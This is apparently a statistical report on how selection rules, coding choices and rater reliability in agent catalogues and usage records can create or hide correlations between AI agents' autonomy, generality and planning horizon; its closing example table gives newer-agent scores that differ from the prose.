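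The two studies score well-specified work differently. Anthropic's classifier gives translation some of the lowest autonomy scores, because the original text largely determines the translation. Shao and colleagues find some of the highest AI independence in tasks with well-specified outputs, such as format conversion, because people have little to add after the first prompt. Anthropic's scale measures how many choices the AI has, while Shao and colleagues' scale measures how little the person takes part. Complex work leaves more choices open and also gives people more reason to get involved, so autonomy can rise with complexity on the first scale and fall on the second. This report defines autonomy as acting without a person's input or approval, which is closer to the second scale.

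### What each record lacks

The table lists what each record of agents contains on the three dimensions.

| Record | Autonomy | Generality | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls on the public interface, Anthropic | Score from 1 to 10; human involvement | Field of each call, but not the range of any one agent | Missing; goal complexity only |
| Claude Code turns, Anthropic | Automatic approval, interruptions, Claude's own stops | Missing; one product, used mainly for software | Clock time per turn |
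| Claude Code sessions, Anthropic | Who makes planning and execution decisions | Nine kinds of work, within one product | Actions per prompt |
| Comet requests, Yang and colleagues | Missing | Topics, tasks and websites | Missing |
| Search and Computer, Yang and colleagues | Minutes of autonomous work | Occupations and types of task | The same minutes, so not separate from autonomy |
| Codex requests, Johnston and colleagues | Missing | Mix of tasks, by group of users | Estimated human time per request |

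The Claude Code sessions come closest to covering autonomy, generality and planning horizon together. Decisions and actions vary within each session, but each session has only one label for its kind of work, so breadth can be seen only across many sessions. Anyone with the underlying data could group the sessions by user and test whether people who bring more kinds of work also delegate more decisions and longer runs. The correlation across users of one product could differ from the correlation across products.

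Filling a gap in one record with data from another is risky, even for the same product. Comet has usage data on breadth and a catalogue rating for autonomy, but they describe different versions of the agent. Yang and colleagues' usage data stop on 22 October 2025 because Perplexity began rolling out a major update the next day, which let the agent work across several browser tabs instead of in a single web environment. Staufer and colleagues describe Comet as it stood on 31 December, after the update.

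## How can the choice of entries create or hide a correlation?

A correlation calculated from a catalogue would describe only the agents in that catalogue, even if every agent were scored accurately. The selection rules of both agent indexes refer to autonomy and generality, the qualities that the correlation would compare. Selecting agents on those qualities can weaken a correlation that exists in the market, or produce one that doesn't exist there.

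### Cutting off one end of a scale

For example, entrance exam scores may predict later grades well among all university applicants but poorly among those who get in, because nearly all admitted students scored high. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

A standard formula gives its size. Let r be the correlation in the whole population. Let u be the spread (standard deviation) of the restricted variable in the sample, divided by its spread in the population. The correlation in the sample is then:

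r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose that autonomy rises by a fixed amount with each level of generality, with some scatter around the line. Leaving out narrow agents changes neither the slope nor the scatter. It only reduces the part of the variation in autonomy that generality accounts for, from r² to r²u². The scatter, 1 − r², then makes up more of what is left, so the correlation falls. With r = 0.6 and u = 0.4:

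r′ = 0.24 / √(0.64 + 0.0576) ≈ 0.29

| Spread in the sample ÷ spread in the population (u) | Sample correlation if the true value is 0.6 | Sample correlation if the true value is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

A sample with too many extreme cases has the opposite effect, as the top row shows. Someone who picks contrasting examples to illustrate a scale, such as a Go program and a general assistant, will tend to find a stronger correlation than exists across the market.

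The formula applies to Pearson's correlation, which uses the distances between scores as well as their order. Range restriction also weakens Kendall's tau, but not by exactly the same amount.

The 2025 AI Agent Index restricts generality in this way by excluding domain-specific agents. This removes most agents below level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the first level that spans different domains, so most of the 30 products are probably at levels 3 and 4.

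If the whole market were spread evenly over levels 1 to 4, and the Index evenly over levels 3 and 4, u would be about 0.45, and a true correlation of 0.6 between generality and autonomy would appear as 0.32. If four fifths of the indexed products were at level 3 and the rest at level 4, it would appear as 0.26. These spreads are guesses, since nobody has scored the whole market. Without the market's actual spread, nobody can use the formula to recover the true correlation from the Index.

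A coarser scale makes this worse. Lassiter and Bent describe an older scheme, by Morris and colleagues, with only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. All 30 products would presumably count as general, so u would be zero and the correlation could not be calculated.

### Separate minimums and combined standards

Including only agents from a narrow range of a trait weakens existing correlations. Selection may also create a correlation, depending on whether agents must pass a separate minimum on each trait or a single standard that combines the traits.

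If a set contains 16 agents, one for each pairing of four autonomy levels with four generality levels, the correlation between the two traits is zero. An index that includes only the agents with autonomy of at least 2 and generality of at least 3 would keep six of them, one for each pairing of the remaining levels, and the correlation would still be zero. The same is true for any two independent traits with a separate minimum for each, because knowing that an agent meets one minimum doesn't help predict its level on the other trait.

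If we instead keep those of the 16 agents whose autonomy and generality levels add up to at least 6, six again remain. An agent at level 2 on one scale is included only if it is at level 4 on the other. The correlation among these six is −0.5.

An "at least one" rule has the same effect on yes-or-no traits. Take 100 agents, of which half are highly autonomous and half are broad, with the two traits unrelated. There are 25 agents in each of the four combinations. Drop the 25 that have neither trait, and the correlation among the remaining 75 is:

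φ = (25 × 0 − 25 × 25) / √(50 × 25 × 50 × 25) = −0.5

In general, if a share p of agents has each trait, the correlation is −(1 − p), so it would be −0.8 for traits that only 20% of agents have. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox. Someone who saw only the 75 agents might conclude that companies give narrow agents more freedom, although the pattern exists only because the rule removed the other agents.

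The steps by which Staufer and colleagues chose their products are a mixture of the two kinds.

| Step | Kind of filter | Likely effect on the correlation between autonomy and generality |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model searches for "actually agentic" products | Mostly an overall impression, so close to a combined standard | Pushes it down by an unknown amount |
| Agency rules: a product must meet all four | Separate minimums | Weakens a real correlation but creates none |
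| Impact rules: a product must meet any one of three | Combined standard, but for fame, company value and type of developer | None, unless one of these depends on autonomy or generality |
| Practicality rules: a product must meet all three | Separate minimums | Weakens a real correlation, mainly by excluding specialists |

The agency rules work as separate minimums only if the annotators apply them separately. Staufer and colleagues fully annotated ambiguous cases before deciding whether to include them. An annotator unsure whether a product was general enough might have let its high autonomy make up for limited generality, which would turn the rules into a combined standard for borderline products. The paper doesn't describe how these decisions were made.

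Casper and colleagues' earlier catalogue, *The AI Agent Index*, relied more on an overall judgement. They compared each system with ChatGPT-4o on Chan and colleagues' four characteristics of agency, and on that basis rejected Taskade, Talkdesk and IBM's watsonx, among others. If strength on one characteristic could make up for weakness on another, the four would be negatively correlated among the 67 systems included, even if they were unrelated in the market. A researcher who found no correlation between autonomy and planning horizon among those 67 systems could not rule out that the selection rule had hidden a positive correlation in the market.

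### The searches behind the candidate list

Staufer and colleagues' searches resemble a combined standard because a language model searching for the most significant, "actually agentic" products doesn't apply numerical minimums. It presumably favours products that people describe as impressive agents overall, whether because they are very independent or because they handle a wide range of tasks.

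The size of the effect depends on how much autonomy and generality influence which agents a search returns. AIAgentsList.com, one of the lists that Staufer and colleagues used for cross-checking, has over 600 entries. Suppose 600 agents have unrelated scores for autonomy and generality, each following a bell curve, and a search returns the top 95 on some overall ranking.

| Share of the variation in the ranking that comes from autonomy and generality, in equal parts | Correlation between them among the top 95 |
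|---|---|
| All of it | −0.67 |
| Half | −0.25 |
| A fifth | −0.09 |

The bottom row seems the most realistic, because the searches also depended on fame, company size and what had been written about each product. If so, the searches alone would have created only a slight negative correlation.

Staufer and colleagues publish their prompts in full, and the prompts didn't all use the same standard. In one, they asked ChatGPT for coding agents that could also take non-coding actions and supported the Model Context Protocol. In a follow-up message, they told Claude that "actually agentic" meant "all of these capabilities". Both amount to setting a separate minimum for each capability.

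Under the criteria in another message to Claude, specialised agents qualified only if they were more significant than the others, for example with "even more users". The narrow products among the candidates may therefore be unusually popular. If popular narrow agents differ in autonomy from obscure ones, the candidate list misrepresents narrow agents in general. For instance, a cautious company might keep a person in charge of a widely used product, while a start-up with few customers lets its agent run alone.

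### The products that dropped out

Staufer and colleagues report 95 candidates for *The AI Agent Index*, but their published list has 96 lines. The Index's website names the final 30 agents. One of them, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, has no line of its own in the candidate list. Another, Google's Gemini Enterprise, seems to be listed there as Google Agentspace. Allowing for name changes, 67 of the 96 lines match no agent in the Index.

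About 18 of the 67 are tools for writing software, including Aider, Cline, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Replit Agent, Sourcegraph Cody and Windsurf. Three others are also clearly specialists: Harvey in law, Sierra in customer service and Sakana's AI Scientist in research. Many of the rest are toolkits for building agents, such as CrewAI and OpenAI's Agent SDK, which probably failed the requirement that people can use the product without software engineering skill. This sorting is based on what the products do, because the paper gives no reasons for individual rejections.

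The boundary between a coding specialist and a general-purpose agent is also debatable. The Index includes Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex because they can do other work by writing code. It leaves out Cline and OpenHands, which can also run commands on a computer. Cline probably wasn't left out for lack of users, since *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) reports that it had 3.7 million installs in the marketplace for VS Code, a popular code editor.

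The 21 specialists could determine the sign of the correlation. Treat the 30 indexed products as broad and the 21 specialists as narrow, and suppose that 15 of the 30 can reach L4 or above, which is close to the number that the published levels suggest. If only 5 of the specialists can reach L4, then broader products are more autonomous:

φ = (15 × 16 − 15 × 5) / √(30 × 21 × 20 × 31) ≈ 0.26

If 16 of the specialists can reach L4, the result is −0.26. Either case seems possible, since the specialists range from editors that suggest code as a programmer types to agents that take a task description and work on it alone. Staufer and colleagues published autonomy levels only for the final 30. They may also have levels for some rejected products, because they fully annotated ambiguous cases.

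Combining products into a single entry can also change the result. If a company sold both a ready-made agent and a tool for building agents, and the two served similar uses, Staufer and colleagues listed them as one product and described the most capable agent that a customer could get from either. For example, a company's assistant might have autonomy 3 and generality 4, while agents built with its other product have autonomy 5 and generality 2. The more autonomous product is the less general one, but a single entry that takes the highest score on each dimension would have autonomy 5 and generality 4, close to the top on both. Large companies have more products to combine, so this practice could make autonomy and generality seem to rise together.

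### Fame and secrecy

Neither autonomy nor generality is part of the impact rules, but both may affect how famous a product is. If people mostly talk about agents that are strikingly independent or versatile, a popularity threshold tends to exclude agents that are low on both, which lowers the correlation among the entries that remain.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of public interest favour consumer products over enterprise ones. They estimate search volume from each product's five most popular search terms, and people may not search by name for an agent built into a larger product. A little-known enterprise agent can still enter the Index if its developer has a billion-dollar valuation, but an equally obscure agent from a small company cannot, so the Index covers small companies' agents mainly when they are well known.

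Gao and colleagues provide some evidence on how popular agents differ from others. They score 50 agents on benchmark results, adoption, public sentiment and the health of the project behind each agent. Benchmark results and adoption are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05. But an agent without published benchmark results gets a neutral score of 0.5, so agents of very different ability can share a score. This is another form of range restriction, and it would weaken any measured link between ability and adoption. Among the 35 agents with public code, a score that combines benchmarks and sentiment has a correlation of 0.52 with the number of GitHub stars. A threshold of 20,000 stars would therefore probably favour agents that are more capable or better liked. It would also exclude most of the 50 agents, since only 16 have even 1,000 stars.

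Adding entries can reverse a correlation, as a study by Gao and colleagues shows, although it doesn't cover autonomy, generality or planning horizon. Among their first 36 agents, sentiment and adoption had a weak positive correlation. When they added 14 more, including several popular tools with mixed reviews, the correlation became −0.29. They describe their explanation for the change as after the fact and expect that the sign may shift again as the list grows.

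Among the 11 agents with published scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, adoption and ability are strongly negatively correlated. Gao and colleagues warn that this doesn't generalise, because the group has too many capable closed-source products, such as Codex and Devin, whose adoption doesn't appear in the study's public measures and so counts as zero. Studying only those 11 agents would have led to the opposite conclusion from studying the 35 with public code.

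The 2025 AI Agent Index also leaves out the agents that companies build for their own staff. Pan and colleagues' survey suggests that many of these agents do one kind of work and stop after a few steps. Staff at AI companies may have broad agents that run with less supervision than the public versions, though Staufer and colleagues note that systems inside the leading AI companies are much more opaque than the ones they index. If both groups are as described, the Index lacks many agents that are low on both autonomy and generality and a few that are high on both, and adding them would raise the correlation. Adding in-house agents that do one job on their own, such as the code converter that Pan and colleagues describe, would lower it.

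### Sampling tool calls instead of agents

A catalogue counts each product once, however many users it has. But in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, an agent that makes a hundred times as many calls as another is a hundred times as likely to appear in each draw, so a correlation across calls mostly describes the busiest agents.

This weighting can create a correlation between unrelated traits. If 100 agents include 25 with each combination of high or low autonomy and broad or narrow scope, the two traits are uncorrelated across agents, but their correlation across calls depends on how many calls each kind of agent makes.

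| Pattern of calls per agent | Narrow, supervised | Narrow, autonomous | Broad, supervised | Broad, autonomous | Correlation across calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agents with both traits make many calls | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.41 |
| Each trait adds 40 calls | 10 | 50 | 50 | 90 | −0.19 |
| Autonomy triples the calls and breadth doubles them | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 0 |

In the bottom row, autonomous agents still dominate the sample, but to the same degree among broad and narrow agents, so the traits remain unrelated. To know which pattern applies, Anthropic would have to count the calls each agent makes. It could then divide each call's weight by the number of calls from the same agent, so that every agent counted equally. Anthropic couldn't reliably link calls into sessions, so it can't correct the published results this way.

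Both weightings are valid. The correlation across agents describes the products companies build, so a regulator deciding which products to inspect would want this correlation. A regulator monitoring traffic might want the correlation across calls, which describes the kind of agent behind a typical action.

### How many agents are enough?

Suppose someone scored the 30 indexed products and found a correlation of 0.3 between autonomy and generality. To see how much of this could be chance, we can use Fisher's method, which first converts the correlation r to a value z with a roughly normal distribution:

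z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) ≈ 0.31

The standard error of z is 1 / √(n − 3), or about 0.19 for 30 agents. The 95% interval for z is 0.31 ± 1.96 × 0.19, which converts back to correlations from about −0.07 to 0.60. So the result would be compatible with both no correlation and a strong one.

The same method shows how many agents a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs:

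n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.31)² + 3 ≈ 85

| True correlation among the sampled agents | Agents needed for an 80% chance of detecting it | Chance of detecting it with 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 194 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 36% |
| 0.4 | 47 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 81% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 95% |

Range restriction adds to the problem of a small sample by increasing the number of agents a study needs. If the correlation across the whole market were 0.6, a study of 20 agents drawn from that market would probably detect it. In a sample with u = 0.4, the same relationship appears as a correlation of 0.29, and the study would need about 93 agents to detect it. Scoring all 96 lines of the candidate list would nearly solve both problems, since it would bring back many of the specialists and give about an 85% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

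These figures are somewhat optimistic. They apply to Pearson's correlation between continuous scores, but five-step autonomy levels produce many ties. They are also calculated as if the products were independent, but the 30 products come from only 22 developers, with five from OpenAI, and products from one company often share models and design habits. If additional products from the same company added no information, there would in effect be 22 observations, and the interval around 0.3 would run from about −0.14 to 0.64.

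The claim that all three dimensions rise together requires three positive correlations, which are harder to establish than one. If the test for each correlation had an 80% chance of success and the tests were independent, all three would succeed only about half the time. In practice the tests share data, so the chance could be higher or lower, but not below 40%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the products are a random sample of the market. The 2025 AI Agent Index is closer to a full count of the products that met its inclusion rules on 31 December 2025. A correlation calculated for those products alone would have no sampling error. For deployed agents in general, the larger uncertainty comes from the inclusion rules. Adding more products under the same rules would narrow the interval without removing the bias the rules introduce.

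## How can the coding of entries create or hide a correlation?

To code a catalogue, someone reads the public documents about each product and turns them into scores. The coding rules can shift a correlation as much as the choice of products can.

### One field for two dimensions

The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) covers autonomy and planning in one field, "Autonomy level and planning depth", but gives levels only for autonomy. Its occasional remarks about planning cannot be ranked, so the Index cannot be used to tell whether autonomy and planning horizon are correlated.

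A researcher who took the field's name literally might use the level as the score for both autonomy and planning horizon, which would make the correlation exactly 1. A more careful researcher would look in the documentation for the length of each agent's plans. Suppose she found clear evidence for 10 of the 30 products and guessed the other 20 from their autonomy levels. Even if autonomy and horizon were unrelated, she would get a correlation of about 20/30, or 0.67.

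### From a range to a single number

Most autonomy entries are ranges, and a rank correlation needs one number per product. The table shows four products under three simple rules.

| Product | Levels in the Index | Lowest | Midpoint | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | L1–L4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2–L4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comet | L4–L5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Breeze | L1–L3 in design, L5 deployed | 1 | 3 | 5 |

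Breeze ties for last place if we rank products by their lowest autonomy level and for first place if we rank them by their highest. Staufer and colleagues call Comet's L4–L5 the highest autonomy in the Index, which is true of whole products but not if we compare Comet with a deployed Breeze agent.

The correlation depends on which level we choose from each product's autonomy range. Suppose someone ranks the four products by breadth, from narrowest to broadest, as Breeze, Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent, Comet. (Claude Code's place is debatable.) Kendall's tau between breadth and autonomy is then 0.83 with the lowest levels, 0.5 with the midpoints and 0 with the highest, and each of these three rules is easy to defend. If we may pick any level within each product's range, tau can be as high as 1 or as low as −0.5.

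The right way to treat a range entry depends on why it is a range. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft how much autonomy they would accept from AI. They sorted 1,535 written responses onto a five-level scale adapted from earlier research on automation, and used labels such as L3–L4 where the wording left two levels open, for example when a developer let the AI act but mentioned neither approval nor a veto. Their statistical models treated these labels as interval-censored, which means the true level lies somewhere in the interval and the model allows for every possibility instead of using only the bottom or top level.

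This suits Comet, whose card in the AI Agent Index gives L4–L5 only because the annotator couldn't tell which level applied. It doesn't suit Claude Code, which has no single hidden level because it works at L1 in plan mode and at L4 with automatic approval. It is better to give each configuration its own row, with its own autonomy, breadth and horizon. However, two rows for Claude Code share a maker and a model, so they don't count as two independent products.

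### The most capable agent a customer could build

Annotators were told to describe the most capable agent a customer could build on a platform. This makes sense for someone who wants to know the most a product can do, and it means annotators don't have to guess what a typical customer does. Where a company also sold a ready-made product, Staufer and colleagues focused on the customisable one, so for Microsoft they chose Copilot Studio over Microsoft 365 Copilot.

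Taking the highest score on each dimension, like merging a company's products into one entry, causes problems when someone compares several dimensions. A customer might build one agent that pays invoices overnight without human involvement, and another that answers many kinds of questions from staff but changes nothing without permission. The entry would then combine the first agent's autonomy with the second's generality, describing an agent that nobody has built.

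Staufer and colleagues assigned annotators to categories of fields, not to products, and the annotation guide refers to the "most capable agents" in the plural. The person who filled in a product's tools and the person who filled in its autonomy level may therefore have had different agents in mind. Having one annotator pick a single agent and score everything about it would avoid this mismatch.

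Scoring a platform by the highest level any of its agents reaches on each dimension can create a large correlation, because a platform that allows many kinds of agent gets many chances at a high score. Suppose autonomy and generality each run from 1 to 5, with every level equally common among agents and no relation between the two. Half the products in a catalogue are single agents. The other half are platforms with ten agents each, scored by the highest autonomy and the highest generality among the ten. Single agents average 3 on both dimensions, and platforms average about 4.9. Across the whole catalogue, the correlation between autonomy and generality is about 0.46, even though the two are unrelated among the agents themselves.

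### When the documents are silent

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the Index's 1,350 fields, or 17%. They entered "None found" when they were confident that no public information existed, "None" when they had confirmed that a feature was absent, "Not applicable" when a field didn't concern the product, and "UNSURE" when the information might exist somewhere. Most of the gaps are in the fields on safety and on how agents behave towards other systems, so the autonomy levels are less affected than the total suggests.

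The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Comet's card lists approval requirements as "Not applicable", although according to its autonomy entry the annotator just hadn't come across a request for approval. Someone who read only the approval field would conclude that Comet never asks for approval. By contrast, the card for ChatGPT Agent lists checking out a shopping cart as a case that needs the user's input.

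If a researcher reads a missing approval rule as no approval, poorly documented products will look more autonomous than they are. The same products may look narrow, because their makers describe fewer uses. Together the two errors produce a negative correlation. For example, take 40 products, ten for each combination of high or low autonomy and broad or narrow scope, so that the correlation is zero. Half of each group has poor documentation, and the researcher codes all 20 of these products as highly autonomous and narrow. There are now 25 autonomous narrow products and 5 in each of the other groups:

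φ = (5 × 5 − 25 × 5) / √(30 × 10 × 10 × 30) ≈ −0.33

Excluding the poorly documented products would give the right answer here, because documentation was equally poor in all four groups. In the Index, documentation varies by product type. Information is missing from 66% of safety fields for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Dropping incomplete entries would therefore remove more enterprise agents than chat agents, and these types differ in autonomy.

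### Would two annotators give the same level?

The first annotators and the reviewers of the 2025 AI Agent Index differed on only 37 of the 1,350 entries, but all 30 autonomy entries could be among those 37.

The reviewers also started from a finished entry. People tend to accept a plausible existing answer, even if they might have reached a different one by coding the product from scratch. The GPT-5.2 check has the same weakness, because the prompts that Staufer and colleagues publish include the current annotation.

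A proper test has two people code the same products without seeing each other's answers, then corrects their agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators decide for each of 30 products whether it can reach L4. Both say "yes" for 25 products and both say "no" for one. They disagree on the other four, with each annotator saying "yes" to two of them. They therefore agree on 26 of the 30 products, or 87%. But each says "yes" 90% of the time, so they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa is only 0.26.

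This form of kappa counts a disagreement between L4 and L5 the same as one between L1 and L5. For three raters and an ordered scale, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends Krippendorff's alpha, which can give more weight to disagreements between levels that are further apart. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The paper sets a minimum alpha of 0.80 for ratings that decide whether to deploy a system.

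Raters can agree closely when they judge autonomy, or barely more than chance would predict. Choudhuri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.94 between researchers and an alpha of 0.93 for three raters. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three raters marked the points in agents' runs where somebody should step in. Their observed disagreement was 0.274, against 0.287 expected by chance, which gives an alpha of about 0.05. One rater marked 15 points and another only 6.

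The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap. Choudhuri and colleagues wrote rules based on what a response contained. For instance, a required approval ruled out the levels above L3. The other raters had to judge the right moment to intervene. Assigning a level to a product from its documentation seems closer to the first task if the documentation describes the approval steps, and closer to the second if the annotator has to infer them.

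Random disagreement hides a correlation. If each score has a reliability between 0 and 1, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between products, the expected correlation is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

If the true correlation is 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.54 when both reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.39 when they are 0.7 and 0.6. Without a measure of agreement for the Index's levels, nobody can tell which case applies.

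### One judge for several scores

Errors that shift two scores in the same direction create a correlation between them. Suppose autonomy and generality are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of one level, and two annotators each score half the products on both. If one annotator scores everything one level higher than the other, the measured correlation becomes 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2.

Staufer and colleagues largely avoided this because the same person filled in a given category of fields for every product, so a generous annotator leaves the ranking unchanged. This division of work also limits the halo effect, in which a general impression of a product colours each separate judgement of it. An annotator impressed by a product's tools can't raise its autonomy level if someone else assigns that level. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applies the same idea to AI judges, which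 assess one criterion at a time in its main runs.

The protection works only between categories. One category covers the autonomy level, approval rules, monitoring and stop controls, so one annotator's impression could affect them all. Planning depth is in the same category because it shares a field with autonomy, even though these are the two scores that most need different annotators.

The problem is more serious in usage records, because a single AI model usually does all the scoring. Anthropic had Claude score each tool call for both autonomy and risk. An alarming call may get higher scores on both, which would make the two appear to rise together. Risk isn't one of the three dimensions compared here, but Claude also labeled both human involvement and task complexity for the finding that a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

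*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gives an idea of how strong halo can be, although it concerns essays. It measures residual halo, the correlation left between a judge's scores for different traits after allowing for the quality of the essays. Across 12 AI judges, residual halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. On two sets of essays that human raters scored with the same instrument, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. But the same human raters' residual halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.59 depending on how the study calibrated the measure, so none of these numbers can be used to correct Anthropic's data.

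Anthropic checked Claude's labels for human involvement by hand and found that almost all the errors were cases where Claude saw a person when nobody was involved. If Claude made this mistake for 20% of unattended calls, whatever their complexity, the true shares of calls with human involvement would be 84% and 59%, a wider gap than the published one. An error rate that doesn't vary with complexity therefore can't produce the gap.

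Coding errors can create or hide a correlation if they are more common in some groups of entries than in others. Claude labelled 13% of the simplest calls and 33% of the most complex as unattended. For the true shares to be equal, it would have to mistake at least 61% of the unattended simple calls for attended ones (1 − 13/33), even if it made no such mistakes on the complex calls. Claude probably did make this mistake more often on simple calls. Anthropic's example is a transcript that contains a user's message only because the agent is moderating or analysing it, and that kind of work is probably simple more often than complex. But an error rate of 61% is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Claude was "sometimes" wrong. Claude's errors may well exaggerate the link between complexity and autonomy, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

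Anthropic also let Claude answer "not inferable" instead of guessing, and validated the classifications against internal data where it could, though privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the customer data by hand. It uses the autonomy and risk scores only to compare actions, so a constant error doesn't matter, because adding a point to every score leaves the order unchanged. Halo can still distort the comparisons because it raises the scores of some calls more than others.

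### Averages of many actions

Anthropic plots the average autonomy and risk of each cluster of similar tool calls. The correlation across these averages can be much stronger than the correlation across individual calls, or have the opposite sign.

For example, people might supervise riskier types of work more closely, so that clusters with higher risk have lower autonomy. Within the cluster of software fixes, however, the riskiest calls might be the ones that nobody checks. Risk and autonomy would then be negatively correlated across clusters but positively correlated within that one.

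If each score varies partly between clusters and partly within them, the two correlations combine as follows, where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of variation in each score that lie between clusters:

r(actions) = r(between) × √(s₁s₂) + r(within) × √((1 − s₁)(1 − s₂))

Suppose a fifth of the variation in both scores lies between clusters, and the cluster averages have a correlation of 0.8. If the scores are unrelated within clusters, the correlation across single actions is only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the scores have a correlation of −0.3 within clusters, the correlation across single actions is 0.16 − (0.8 × 0.3) = −0.08.

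The same formula applies to the correlation of 0.68 between autonomy and token use in Anthropic's June 2026 report, which compared averages for more than 30 kinds of output. If the kind of output accounted for half the variation in both measures, and the two were unrelated within each kind, the correlation across individual conversations would be 0.34. If it accounted for a tenth, the correlation would be 0.07.

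Averages do have the advantage that random scoring errors mostly cancel out in a large cluster, whereas they weaken a correlation across single calls. The cluster plot may be the better evidence for a question about kinds of work. But Anthropic excludes clusters with too few distinct calls or customers, so an unusual agent that only a handful of companies run will not appear in the plot.

### Scales that keep the dimensions apart

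In *INSYTE*, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues propose a scheme that avoids several of these problems. They score AI systems from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, four of which are relevant to this question.

| Level | Breadth | Depth | Independence from intervention | Independence from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One type of task | One routine step | Needs constant intervention to work at all | Needs constant monitoring |
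| 1 | Variants of one type | A few routine steps | Needs frequent intervention, or only informs people's decisions | Needs regular checks while it works |
| 2 | A few types | A few complex steps or many routine ones | Needs occasional intervention to work at its best, or directs people's decisions | Needs checks in exceptional circumstances |
| 3 | Variants of a few types | Many steps, some of them complex | Needs minimal intervention, only for extended operation | A person assesses each finished job |
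| 4 | Many types | Many steps, most of them complex | Needs occasional intervention at most, even for extended operation | Regular audits afterwards |
| 5 | Variants of many types | Many very complex steps | Needs none | Audits only after accidents or incidents |

A single autonomy level mixes an agent's independence from intervention with its independence from oversight, and the two can differ. A developer who turns on automatic approval in Claude Code but watches every step gives it a lot of independence from intervention and very little from oversight. Someone who approves each payment an agent makes but never looks at the rest of its work does roughly the reverse.

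Porter and colleagues also have users score variants of a system separately, so users don't have to reduce a range to one number. One of their evaluators scored an air traffic control system both as an adviser to people and as an autonomous system. In their online worksheet, they ask for a written reason for every level, so a second person can see where a disagreement comes from.

The scales still overlap in places. Two levels of independence from intervention mention extended operation, and Porter and colleagues treat planning over extended periods as one sign of depth, so a long-running agent could score higher on both scales. Depth also mixes length with difficulty, so at level 2 an agent that takes many routine steps gets the same score as one that takes a few complex steps.

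Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the scheme in two rounds. The share who found the process manageable rose from 57% in the first round to 100% in the second, after Porter and colleagues had clarified the descriptions. Some still found it hard to choose between levels 2 and 3, particularly for breadth and depth, the scales closest to generality and planning horizon. The trial tested whether people found the scheme usable and useful, but a usable scheme doesn't guarantee that two people would give the same system the same levels. Porter and colleagues also recommend that a team of specialists who know the system well apply the scheme, and outsiders working from a company's website can't meet that standard.

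Another approach is to score an agent from its orchestration code, the program that decides when the model runs, which tools it can use and when a person has to approve something. Cihon et al. do this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, scoring impact and oversight separately, without running the agent or relying on its maker's description. They demonstrate the method on applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for making agents. It would apply to only a small part of the 2025 AI Agent Index, because 23 of the 30 products are fully closed source. For one of the other seven, n8n, the platform's code would show which approval steps a customer can add to an agent, but not which ones customers use.

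## Why might the three rise together or come apart?

Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A better model can do more kinds of work and stay on track through longer tasks, so one upgrade could raise both generality and planning horizon in every product built on it.

Generality and planning horizon can rise together even if the model is much better at some kinds of work than others. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but the horizons had very different lengths. Suppose a model's horizon is 4 hours in software, 30 minutes in data analysis and 4 minutes in bookkeeping, and people only bother to delegate jobs that would take them an hour or more. An agent built on this model is useful only in software. If each horizon doubles four times, they become 64 hours, 8 hours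 and 64 minutes, and the agent is useful in all three fields.

A shared cause produces a correlation only if it differs from one agent to the next. If differences between models account for a share s₁ of the variation in generality and s₂ of the variation in horizon, and nothing else links the two, the correlation is:

r = √(s₁s₂)

Suppose ability accounts for half the variance in both measures across a market that mixes old and new models, so the correlation is 0.5. Among agents on current models only, the variance in ability might be a tenth as large. Its share would then fall to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09, and so would the correlation. As the market settles on the same few models, differences between models explain less of the difference between products. But the GPT family includes models of very different ability, so the indexed products may have less in common than the family names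 suggest.

A better model doesn't make an agent more autonomous unless a company or user allows it. The indexed products are built on the same few model families, but their autonomy ranges from L1 to L5.

### Old and new agents in one list

Models improve over time, so a catalogue that mixes generations can show a correlation between autonomy and generality that no single generation has. In an invented example, four older agents have autonomy and generality scores of (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and four newer agents have scores of (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 4) and (5, 5). The correlation is 0.9 across all eight agents but zero within each generation.

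| Group | Scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Older agents | (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2) | 0 |
| Newer agents | (3,3), (3,4), (4,3), (4,4) | 0 |
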